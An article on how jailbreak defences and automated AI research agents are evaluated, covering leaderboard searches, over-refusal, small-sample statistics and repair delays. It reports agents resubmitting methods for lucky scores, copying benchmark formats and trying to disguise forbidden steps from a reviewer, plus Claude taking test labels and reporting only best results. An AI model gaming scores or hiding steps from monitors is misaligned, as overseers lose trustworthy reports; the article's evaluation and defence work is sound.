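To compare the agents with people, the team asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, to spend up to eight hours on an idea for a training method. Seven of the ideas were for jailbreaks, and the best of these closed 10% of the gap. The agents' best result was 67%, but they made 152 attempts and received a score after each one, while each person submitted a single design and never learned how it did. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result, for reasons covered in the next section.

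The five agents, which shared a leaderboard, took 14.5 hours to find a valid method that beat the best human idea, which was one person's first attempt. This was longer than for any of the other six failures in the comparison. The agents seem to have gained more from repeated attempts than from better initial ideas. A fairer experiment would give the people scores too and compare both sides after the same number of attempts.

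The agents were cheap, however. Running five of them for 14.5 hours cost about $290, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the GPUs. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, so eight hours of work on a single idea cost $1,200.

Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents started from the same idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error. The five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, nearly all the methods in all three groups belonged to one of the eight known families of jailbreak defence. If a new jailbreak needs a defence from another family, a search like this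 might not find it.

### Searching with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when only one benchmark guides the search. They ran three more teams of eight agents on Phi-4-mini and gave each team a different benchmark. The agents trained and scored 453 methods in total. The table shows the share of the gap that the methods closed on the benchmark that guided them.

| Benchmark guiding the search | Median agent's best valid method | Methods that passed the refusal check | Methods that refused too much |
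|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | 43.1% | 95.2% |

Almost none of the improvement carried over to other scores. The researchers tested each team's winner on three: the two benchmarks that hadn't guided it and, as Chen and colleagues explain, the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team. One score rose and two fell for each winner, so every winner did worse on at least one of the jailbreak benchmarks that hadn't guided it.

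That average is flawed because it combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts. A repair that stopped more attacks but refused more harmless prompts could also average out near zero. This doesn't change the main finding that a high score on one benchmark didn't reliably mean improvement on the others, because at least one jailbreak score fell for every winner.

The last column of the table shows why the refusal check is necessary. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the methods that refused too much closed far more of the gap than the valid ones. One over-refusing method left the model answering only 6% of harmless prompts. Without the check, the agents would probably have found that the quickest way to top the leaderboard was to refuse nearly everything. The check required the model to answer at least 58% of harmless prompts, but that would be much too low for most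 services.

An agent can also find a version that only just meets such a limit. In a longer search on GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, agents tried to reduce ten safety problems at once without increasing refusals. The best valid version barely passed the refusal check. It closed 9.4% of the gap on harmful assistance, the problem closest to jailbreaks, while a version that failed the check closed 43.2%. The winner of a search like this will probably land close to the limit, so the limit should be set at a level that would still be acceptable if reached.

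A related experiment on prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model processes) shows that relying on one hidden benchmark is also risky. A method found using a single benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden one. On two other benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it. A tester who had checked only the hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method generalised almost perfectly. The main jailbreak search also had just one hidden benchmark, so its result there is weaker evidence than it first appears.

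The methods at the top of a leaderboard may not be much safer than those in the middle either. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on methods from different parts of the ranking. On deception, where a lower score is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. They didn't repeat this for jailbreaks, and they tested only four methods per failure, but the results suggest that the second half of a long search can add more to the benchmark score than to safety.

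### Resubmitting work for a luckier score

Some agents found that they could raise their scores by resubmitting the same method unchanged. Model answers and judges' verdicts can vary between runs, so a later attempt can score higher by chance. This helps the agent if the leaderboard keeps the best result.

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods from their main searches, which covered all ten failures. One model flagged suspicious passages, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged records in full. They confirmed 39 cases (2.4%), some of which fell into more than one category.

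| What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran the same model again in the hope of a higher score | 26 |
| Wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer | 8 |

One agent called the scoring "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating the run was the rational choice. Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three of a leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The researchers didn't select any of the 39 as a winner.

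The true number could be higher, since these are only the cases the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Anthropic also reports that Claude has cheated more seriously elsewhere, by taking test labels from a remote server and by reporting only its best results.

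Few-shot jailbreak benchmarks would have the same problem. A fixed guard classifies a given prompt the same way every time, so luck has little effect on whether a stored attack gets through. But the protected model's answers can vary, and so can the prompts from an attack like PAIR. Once a repair has cut successful attacks to two or three in 600, one lucky run could move that repair to first place.

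Telling agents not to resubmit may not be enough if their main instruction is still to raise the score. Removing the reward for resubmitting would be safer, and it wouldn't require a monitor to work out what an agent intended. The scoring program could average repeated submissions of the same model instead of keeping the best, and the tester could rerun the leading methods on new requests before naming a winner.

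### One example or hundreds of scores

Of the two projects, only A3 is evidence about learning from a few examples, because it starts from one example. The table compares the information each system had in the jailbreak experiments.

| | A3 | Automated alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak examples at the start | One | None from the tests |
| Source of the scores that guide the search | Prompts that A3 generated | Three sets of attacks from existing benchmarks |
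| Number of attempts | 30 training runs | 152 methods |
| What the agents can change | Training data and settings | Training data, settings and the training method itself |
| Final tests | Hypotheses kept out of training | A hidden benchmark and an audit with newly invented disguises |

The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study average about 200 test prompts. At that size, scoring 152 methods on three kinds of attack would mean judging about 90,000 answers. The agents received only the totals, but from these they could learn which methods worked against attacks they had never seen, just as Anna learned about the limericks from her colleague. An operator who has just discovered a jailbreak has no such collection of attacks to test methods on.

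Small training sets can cause the same confusion. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, using about 2,400 training examples. The repair closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment training. But Sonnet 5 chose those examples after scoring more than 50 attempts, so it learned from far more than the 2,400 examples. The result is good evidence that such a search can help a large modern model, but the experiment didn't test what a defender can do with one bug report.

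A new jailbreak may have no benchmark for the agents to search against. Anthropic lists this among the method's limits, since some failures are too rare or too recent for anyone to have built one. Chen and colleagues suggest developing a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. The first half of A3 already does something like this. A defender could give it one observed example, let it generate a few thousand harmful and harmless prompts, and have a team of agents look for the training method that performs best on them.

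A3's prompts all come from the same example, and one process writes and judges them, so they may behave like a single benchmark. If they do, the single-benchmark experiments suggest that agents could find a method that nearly solves the generated test but barely helps against real attacks. Using several models to write the prompts and more than one judge might reduce this risk, and so might adding older jailbreaks to the test.

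A benchmark could measure whether this works by treating the agents' whole search as part of the protocol. The agents would receive one observed example and could build and score any number of their own tests. They would then submit one repaired system, which the tester would run once against hidden attacks, including strategies that did not appear in the search. The agents' developers would have to follow the same rule, because a team that improves its agents after every result on the hidden attacks is also learning from the scores.

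The tester could then repeat the experiment but let the agents see 10 or 100 scores on a separate set of real attacks before they submit. If 100 scores cut the success rate of the hidden attacks from 20% to 5%, most of the remaining protection came from feedback that a defender facing a new jailbreak wouldn't have. If the rate barely moved, the agents had already learned most of what they could from the single example.

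## Comparing protocols when the samples are small

A tester deciding which protocol is better can have less evidence than the number of attack attempts suggests, whether people or AI agents designed the protocols. Peng and colleagues made 600 attempts for each test set, but those attempts used only six strategies, and a good repair leaves very few successful attacks to count.

### Four sample sizes

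A few-shot benchmark has four sample sizes, and a large number of one thing can't make up for a small number of another.

| Sample | Example | What a larger number does |
|---|---|---|
| Observed examples | One jailbreak per strategy | Gives the defender more to learn from |
| Draws of those examples | The same repair, repeated with a different jailbreak | Evens out lucky and unlucky examples |
| Test attempts | 100 new attacks per strategy after each repair | Measures each repaired system more precisely |
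| Attack strategies | Six | Covers more of the ways people attack |

The number of observed examples determines how hard the task is but has little to do with how precise the result is. A defender's job is easier with 25 examples than with one, but if the tester runs the 25-example repair only once, the result still comes from a single repair.

The choice of examples matters because one can be much more useful than another. In the bookshop, Anna's guard learned about crosswords because the customer happened to use one. A tester who runs each repair once can't tell a good protocol from a lucky example. Peng and colleagues don't report repeating their repairs with different examples, but they do average over three target models, which may reduce the effect of luck if each defender saw different examples.

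Suppose a tester uses $S$ strategies, $D$ draws per strategy and $N$ attempts after each repair. The variance of the average attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{strategy}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2}{SD}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{attempt}}^2}{SDN}.$$

$\sigma_{\text{strategy}}$ is the spread of the true ASR between strategies, $\sigma_{\text{draw}}$ is how much the true ASR varies with the observed example, and $\sigma_{\text{attempt}}$ is the randomness of a single attempt. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the average that unlimited testing would give.

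*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly splits the variance of an ordinary test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. Asking the same questions again reduces only the second part.

### Why more attempts soon stop helping

$N$ appears only in the last term of the formula, so if the spread between strategies is 10 percentage points, six strategies leave a standard error of at least $10/\sqrt{6}$, about 4 points, however many attempts the tester makes. In the next table, the spread is 5 points between draws and 30 points between single attempts. The 30-point figure is about right for an ASR near 10%.

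| Strategies | Draws | Attempts per draw | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 100 | 600 | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 1 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 4.6 points |
| 6 | 5 | 100 | 3,000 | 4.2 points |
| 24 | 1 | 25 | 600 | 2.6 points |

Making a hundred times as many attempts barely changes the error, while spreading the original 600 over 24 strategies nearly halves it.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same effect on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that generates many similar problems from each template. Tests of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The usual 95% interval, which treats every problem as independent, contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten. With a fixed set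 of templates, going from five problems per template to ten reduced the error by only about 2%.

Attempts with the same jailbreak strategy probably have less in common than problems from one template, but even a weak resemblance matters when each strategy has many attempts. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attempts per strategy and $\rho$ is the share of variance that comes from differences between strategies. In the example above, leaving out draws, $\rho$ is $100/(100+900)=0.1$. With 100 attempts per strategy, the design effect is 10.9, so 600 attempts give only as much information as about 55 independent ones.

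The formula is somewhat optimistic. It treats the strategies as a random sample, but benchmark builders pick well-known ones and can't sample attacks that haven't been invented yet. It also assumes that each strategy's draws are independent, but in RapidResponseBench one repair uses examples of all six strategies, so a single odd example could affect every score. However, a tester who only wants to know how a protocol does on these six strategies can drop the first term.

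Success rates can also vary widely within a strategy. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring this with

$$\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

If five variants of an attack succeed 2%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 40% of the time, the mean is 10% and the measure is 0.75. A tester who tried only one variant could have reported 2%, 4% or 40%. The paper also recommends counting the requests on which at least one variant succeeds, because an attacker can try every variant.

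### Intervals for rare successes

The usual 95% interval for an attack's success rate is the measured rate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error after $n$ attempts is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If none of 100 attempts succeed, $\hat p=0$ and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 failures don't prove that the attack can never work.

If the true ASR is $p$, all 100 attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 3%. A true ASR of 3% is therefore still plausible after 100 failed attempts (a one-sided 95% bound). When all $n$ attempts fail, the bound is approximately $3/n$, which gives 0.5% for 600 attempts.

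Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against the usual interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

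| Successes in 100 attempts | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 6 | 1.3% to 10.7% | 2.8% to 12.5% |

The usual interval isn't always reliable with a few hundred attempts. A condition that Bowyer and colleagues give implies that the interval extends below zero whenever there are fewer than four successes, even in thousands of attempts. The fine-tuned guard in RapidResponseBench probably let through only two or three in-distribution attacks, so its result needs a Wilson interval or something similar.

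The calculation for zero successes also works for strategies. Suppose a protocol learns to stop all six strategies in a test. If those six are treated as a random sample, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of strategies it can't learn to stop is $1-0.05^{1/6}$, or 39%. With 30 strategies and no failures, the bound would be about 10%.

### Two successes against six

Suppose two attacks in 100 succeed against protocol A, and six in 100 succeed against protocol B. B appears to fail three times as often. But if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 28% of the time (the p-value from Fisher's exact test), and researchers usually want less than 5%.

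Bowyer and colleagues warn that Fisher's test is overly cautious on small samples. The Bayesian method they prefer starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, and for these results it gives a 92% probability that A is better. An operator who has to choose between them could reasonably pick A on that basis, but the evidence is too weak to publish as an established difference.

To find how many attempts would settle the matter, a tester can use Miller's sample-size formula, which in simplified form is

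$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference and $v$ is the variance of the difference on one attempt. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the true rates are 2% and 6% and the protocols are tested on separate attacks, $v$ is $0.02\times0.98+0.06\times0.94=0.076$, so each protocol needs about 370 attempts.

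Running both protocols on the same attacks can reduce that number. If every attack that gets past A also gets past B, $v$ falls to 0.038 and 190 attempts are enough. Pairing works because some attacks are harder to stop than others, and this variation cancels out when both protocols face the same attacks. Tiny samples can still be inconclusive, though. With 100 attempts and complete overlap, four attacks get past B alone and none get past A alone, which gives a p-value of 0.125.

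Stored prompts are easy to pair, but an attack like PAIR generates different prompts for each system. The tester can instead pair the harmful requests and average several runs of the attack on each. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the model being tested.

These calculations concern attempts with one strategy. To compare two protocols over several strategies, a tester can count how many strategies each protocol does better on. If the protocols are equally good, which one does better on a given strategy is like the result of a coin toss.

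| Strategies that A wins | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 0.22 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.03 |
| 5 of 5, with one tie left out | 0.06 |

This sign test is crude because it ignores the size of each win, but it makes few assumptions. Ties are common when both protocols stop nearly everything, and with six strategies, a single tie makes significance at the 5% level impossible. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, applies the same calculation to defences that decide by vote, where even a unanimous vote needs at least six votes to pass the test.

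Resampling, another common way to get an interval, is unreliable with so few strategies. The tester repeatedly picks strategies at random from those in the test and recalculates the average, but six strategies give little information about how much others might differ. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time on a coding benchmark with tasks from only two software projects. Bowyer and colleagues got accurate intervals for grouped questions only from a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate.

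No confidence interval corrects for the judge errors described earlier, because they would recur in a larger sample. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that these errors can even reverse a ranking of attacks.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Comparing many protocols makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance. RapidResponseBench has five protocols, so there are ten pairs to compare. If all five were equally good and the ten comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports 30 results for single-message attacks without correcting for multiple comparisons, but it presents the highlighted ones only as descriptive.

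The simplest adjustment divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.5% for ten pairs. With six strategies, the sign test cannot reach that threshold, because even winning on all six gives a p-value of about 3%. The benchmark would need at least nine strategies.

Picking the protocol with the lowest measured ASR also makes its score look better than it should. Suppose 150 protocols all have a true ASR of 10%, and each measured rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the lowest measured rate will be about 2.6 standard errors below the true one, so the tester will report an ASR of less than 5%. The bias grows slowly with the number of protocols, and is already 1.2 standard errors for the best of five and 1.5 for the best of ten.

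Protocols usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead over the average protocol is real. If true quality and measurement error are both normally distributed, with variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$, the expected real share of the lead is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. When the two variances are equal, half of the lead is luck on average. Testing all the protocols on the same attacks reduces the bias, because errors that affect every protocol equally can't change the winner.

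Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison of the best of the agents' roughly 150 methods with the best human idea. It probably explains little of the gap on jailbreaks, which was 67% for the agents against 10% for the human idea. The human idea was also selected, as the best of seven, and the best of seven equally good ideas looks about 1.4 standard errors too good. If the noise were equal on both sides, selection would favour the agents by only about 1.3 standard errors, so one standard error would have to be more than 40 points to produce the whole 57-point gap.

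Testing the winner again on new attacks removes the bias if the tester reports the new score instead of the better of the two.

### Choosing settings without extra attacks

A developer who chooses a protocol's settings by hand can learn from test scores just as the AI agents did. If the developer tries twenty combinations of settings on 600 attacks and keeps the best, the result no longer measures what a defender can do with one example.

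Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call it tuned few-shot learning when a developer makes choices using more than the few examples provided. They argue that this doesn't count as few-shot learning, because anyone who had the extra examples could train on them. In true few-shot learning, the developer makes every choice using only the few provided.

To see how much the extra examples had helped, Perez and colleagues gave nine language models five examples each of various kinds of fact, such as where people were born. For each kind, they chose from about 12 wordings of the prompt. Choosing a wording with only the five examples gave accuracy 5 to 7 points lower than choosing it with a large set of other questions. It closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. About a quarter of the time, the chosen wording was much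 worse than average. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

The ranking of methods also changed. ADAPET, a method for training a language model on 32 examples, averaged 77.3 on a set of language tests, ahead of two older methods at 76.8 and 74.1. Its developers had chosen some of its settings on a large validation set. When Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings using only the 32 examples, its average fell to about 73, below both older methods. The language models in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, but larger models didn't make choosing settings any easier.

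Older jailbreaks are a defender's one legitimate source of extra data. Perez and colleagues use a separate term, multi-distribution few-shot learning, for choosing a method on other tasks and then applying it to a new one. A defender could tune a protocol on role play and translation attacks, fix every setting, and then defend against Cipher with a single example. This reasonably simulates an operator's position, as long as every protocol in the comparison gets the same older jailbreaks and the tester reports how many there were.

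The older strategies must be unrelated to those in the test. Qiu at first got this wrong by dividing templates at random within each difficulty level. Because the benchmark contains easier and harder versions of the same questions, nearly all the questions used for planning also appeared in the test data. When Qiu separated them properly, the main result didn't change, but one method of calculating intervals proved less reliable than it had seemed. In a jailbreak benchmark, PAIR and the closely related TAP should therefore be on the same side of the split.

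### A procedure for comparing protocols

A tester can put these precautions together in six steps.

1. Give every protocol the same draws. Choose several sets of observed examples in advance, and have each protocol repair the original system from each set.
2. Match the operating points. Set every repaired system to block the same share of harmless prompts, using prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the test.
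3. Run the repaired systems on the same attacks, and calculate the difference between protocols for each strategy before averaging.
4. Use Wilson or Bayesian intervals for individual success rates. For the average difference, base the interval on how much the result varies between strategies.
5. Carry out the first four steps on a group of development strategies. Choose all settings there, and keep a record of every version tried.
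6. Fix the protocols, repeat the first four steps once on strategies that nobody used for selection, and publish the result whatever it is.

In this invented example, a tester has chosen the settings of protocols A and B using eight older strategies. Both systems block 0.5% of harmless prompts. The final test uses six other strategies. For each strategy, the tester makes three separate draws of one example and runs 100 attempts after each repair, so each rate in the table comes from 300 attempts.

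| Strategy (invented results) | ASR with A | ASR with B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Encoding | 0% | 4% | 4 points |
| Many-shot | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| Gradual conversation | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
| Request recast as code | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| Translation | 16% | 11% | −5 points |
| Average | 4% | 8% | 4 points |

Protocol A appears to halve the attack success rate. If the tester treated the 1,800 attempts per protocol as independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, and the p-value would be below one in a million.

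The six differences support a much weaker claim. Their standard deviation is 4.9 points, so the standard error of their average is $4.9/\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.0. With only six values, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, from −1.2 to 9.2 points. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.22. A is probably better on average, but these results don't rule out that B is slightly better over a wider range of strategies.

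The separate draws help to explain the translation result.

| Translation attacks (invented results) | ASR with A | ASR with B |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 3% | 10% |
| Draw 2 | 5% | 11% |
| Draw 3 | 40% | 12% |

A does better than B with two of the examples and very badly with the third. If A's lead on the other five strategies held in every draw, a tester using only draw 1 or draw 2 would have seen A win on all six, with a p-value of 0.03. A tester using only draw 3 would have reported a serious weakness. Before anyone relies on A, its developers should find out how the third example differs from the other two.

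Miller's formula also gives a size for the next test, about 12 strategies with $v=4.9^2$ and $\delta=4$. The number needed is a little higher because the formula assumes a large sample. Making more attempts with the same six strategies would help very little, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error from 2.0 to about 1.9.

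## Judging whether a good score would hold in deployment

Even a large, careful comparison of protocols covers only the period between the defender receiving an example and the repair being ready. On a live service, attackers are also active before anyone notices the jailbreak and after the operator installs the repair.

Peng and colleagues give four conditions for rapid response to prevent real misuse. Operators must find new jailbreaks before many malicious users exploit them, and must release repairs quickly. The repairs must also stop the altered attacks that people try next. The fourth condition is that a single harmful answer must not be disastrous, since the model will give some before it is repaired. RapidResponseBench measures only the third condition, how well repairs generalise, so evidence on the other three has to come from developers and the institutes that test their models.

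### What a delay costs

Suppose attackers make $n$ attempts a day for $T$ days. The ASR is $p_0$ until the operator installs a repair after $d$ days, and $p_1$ from then on. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$n\,[\,d\,p_0+(T-d)\,p_1\,].$$

The table uses 100 attempts a day over 90 days, with an ASR of 50% before the repair.

| Repair installed after | ASR after the repair | Successes before it | Successes after it | Total |
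|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 50 | 178 | 228 |
| 14 days | 2% | 700 | 152 | 852 |
| 14 days | 0.5% | 700 | 38 | 738 |
| 1 day | 9% | 50 | 801 | 851 |

In a benchmark, a repair that leaves an ASR of 0.5% looks four times as good as one that leaves 2%. If both are installed after a 14-day delay, the stronger repair prevents only 114 of the 852 successes that the weaker one would allow. Each day of delay adds 48 successes, so installing the weaker repair two and a half days sooner would prevent slightly more of them than switching to the stronger one. A repair that lets 9% of attacks through but is installed after one day does as well as the 2% repair installed after two weeks.

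The quality of a repair matters more the longer the attacks continue. Over a year, the 2% repair would let through about 700 attacks after the 14-day delay, as many as got through during the delay. The number of daily attempts may also change. If it grows as news of a jailbreak spreads, more attacks will get through on the last days of a delay than on the first.

### Finding the attack in time

The delay includes the time it takes to notice the attack. If the operator has a probability $q$ of noticing each success, an average of $1/q$ attacks will succeed by the time they notice one. At 50 successes a day, noticing one takes about two days if $q$ is 1%, but 20 days if it is 0.1%.

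Monitoring can detect some attackers while they are still developing a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several months of testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. By the end, the testers could find universal jailbreaks, which work for many requests, only by using sophisticated techniques and triggering many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the test, but it expects that its monitoring would normally flag such an attacker and eventually lead to a ban.

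However, the same testers found configuration faults that let malicious content into or out of the system without triggering moderation. An attack that uses such a fault could continue indefinitely. In the example above, suppose one attempt in ten uses a strategy that nobody ever notices, and the operator repairs everything else after a day. The unnoticed strategy would account for 450 of the 655 successes, and a better repair protocol would not prevent any of those 450.

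Operators can't count the attacks they miss. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, so its monitoring does catch real attackers. But those accounts could be nearly all of the users doing this or only a tenth of them.

Paid testing could help estimate the share. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, and one of its stated aims is to test whether monitoring detects attacks. If Anthropic published how many of the winning jailbreaks its monitoring flagged before participants reported them, outsiders could roughly estimate $q$. However, participants have permission to attack the system, and people who want to avoid notice may behave differently.

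Outsiders can find jailbreaks quickly when paid to. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in a week-long contest in February 2025, and one team passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak.

Most bounties reward only serious findings. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks that produce nothing worse than rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. This is a sensible use of a bounty budget, but Peng and colleagues hope that people will try new jailbreaks on minor requests first. Even if they do, the operator gets an early warning only if somebody collects and examines those requests.

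In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticise the confidentiality agreements attached to most bounties, which may prevent a researcher from telling a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, delaying the second company's repair. The article argues for a policy, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but anyone can check what it says about the programmes against their published rules.

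A developer can avoid the initial delay by finding the attack first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for prompt injections that work on the company's browser agent, so that engineers can fix the weaknesses before anyone else exploits them. A developer could search for jailbreaks in the same way.

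### How long repairs take

Few developers publish repair times, and the published figures measure different things. OpenAI says it took one business day to fix two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in 2025. Those were security vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine with a hijacking of the agent, and fixing them may have been quite different from teaching a guard to recognise a new kind of prompt. Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours per update, given earlier, includes the time staff spend confirming the threat but not the time before anyone notices it.

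The best-documented repair of a jailbreak on a leading model is a poor measure of how quickly developers can fix one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it then trained a new classifier, and users regained access on 1 July. Those 19 days include discussions with the government as well as the technical work, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the classifier took.

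The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, which is an in-distribution result. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique. It acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, but doesn't say how much more often.

Suspending access to a model stops every attack immediately but also locks out all legitimate users. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the US think tank CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic neither fixed the jailbreak immediately nor disabled the model. An operator that hasn't fixed a jailbreak in time needs some way to limit access, ideally one that affects fewer people than a full suspension.

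*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Its hypothetical developer retrains the model and its guards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The safety case still allows a month to notice a growing risk and reduce it by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The developer must show that the risk would stay below the limit even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working during that month.

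The researchers call the month an arbitrary stand-in, so it isn't evidence of how fast real developers are. But it seems wise to plan for a repair that takes much longer than usual. In the delay model, a month at an ASR of 50% allows 1,500 successes. A developer who couldn't accept that would need stronger safeguards before release or a quick way to restrict access.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long jailbreaks take to fix in each model. They also dispute Google's position that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The benchmark results support their argument for the training step. But a developer also has to confirm the reported jailbreak, test the fix and release it, and no benchmark measures how long that takes.

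### Attackers who know the defence

Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a particular rapid response system works may design attacks around it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that they could break most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

A benchmark with attacks fixed in advance can't measure how well a defence holds up against attackers who adapt to it. The six variants in RapidResponseBench are the same whichever protocol the defender uses, so none of them targets a weakness that the repair created. A determined attacker would therefore be likely to achieve a higher attack success rate than the out-of-distribution rate the benchmark reports. The ranking of protocols could change too, if the best one against fixed attacks is also the easiest to study and get around.

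Results against known attacks can also become outdated quickly. CNAS reports that by January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. UK AISI published a stronger attack method the next month, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different companies' systems, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's defence would have failed.

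Advocates of rapid response can fairly answer the charge that some attacker will always get through by saying that the operator expects each repair to fail eventually and counts on the next one. The outcome then depends on whether the operator can make repairs faster than attackers find new strategies. The delay model leaves this out by assuming that attackers keep using the same strategy.

If attackers need $g$ days to find a new jailbreak after the operator blocks the last one, and the operator needs $d$ days to block each new one, a working jailbreak exists for a fraction $d/(d+g)$ of the time.

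| Time to find a new jailbreak | Time to repair it | Share of the time that one works |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1 day | 10% |
| 9 days | 14 days | 61% |
| 6 hours | 1 day | 80% |

The last row is pessimistic for most services, because few attackers have UK AISI's skills. Repairs may also make the next search harder. UK AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger over the months in which it attacked them and OpenAI repaired them. The operator can win the race if $g$ keeps growing, even though every individual repair fails, but will keep losing if attackers can make a small change to the last jailbreak and return the same day.

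A benchmark could measure $g$ directly. After each repair, the tester would give a team of attackers a fixed number of hours with the new system, record when they first succeed, and pass that jailbreak to the defender for the next repair. Clymer and colleagues propose a similar measure for safeguards in general, a curve showing how many harmful requests an attacker fulfils in a given time. To include account bans without interrupting the test, they tell attackers when a ban would have happened and add the time needed to get a new account.

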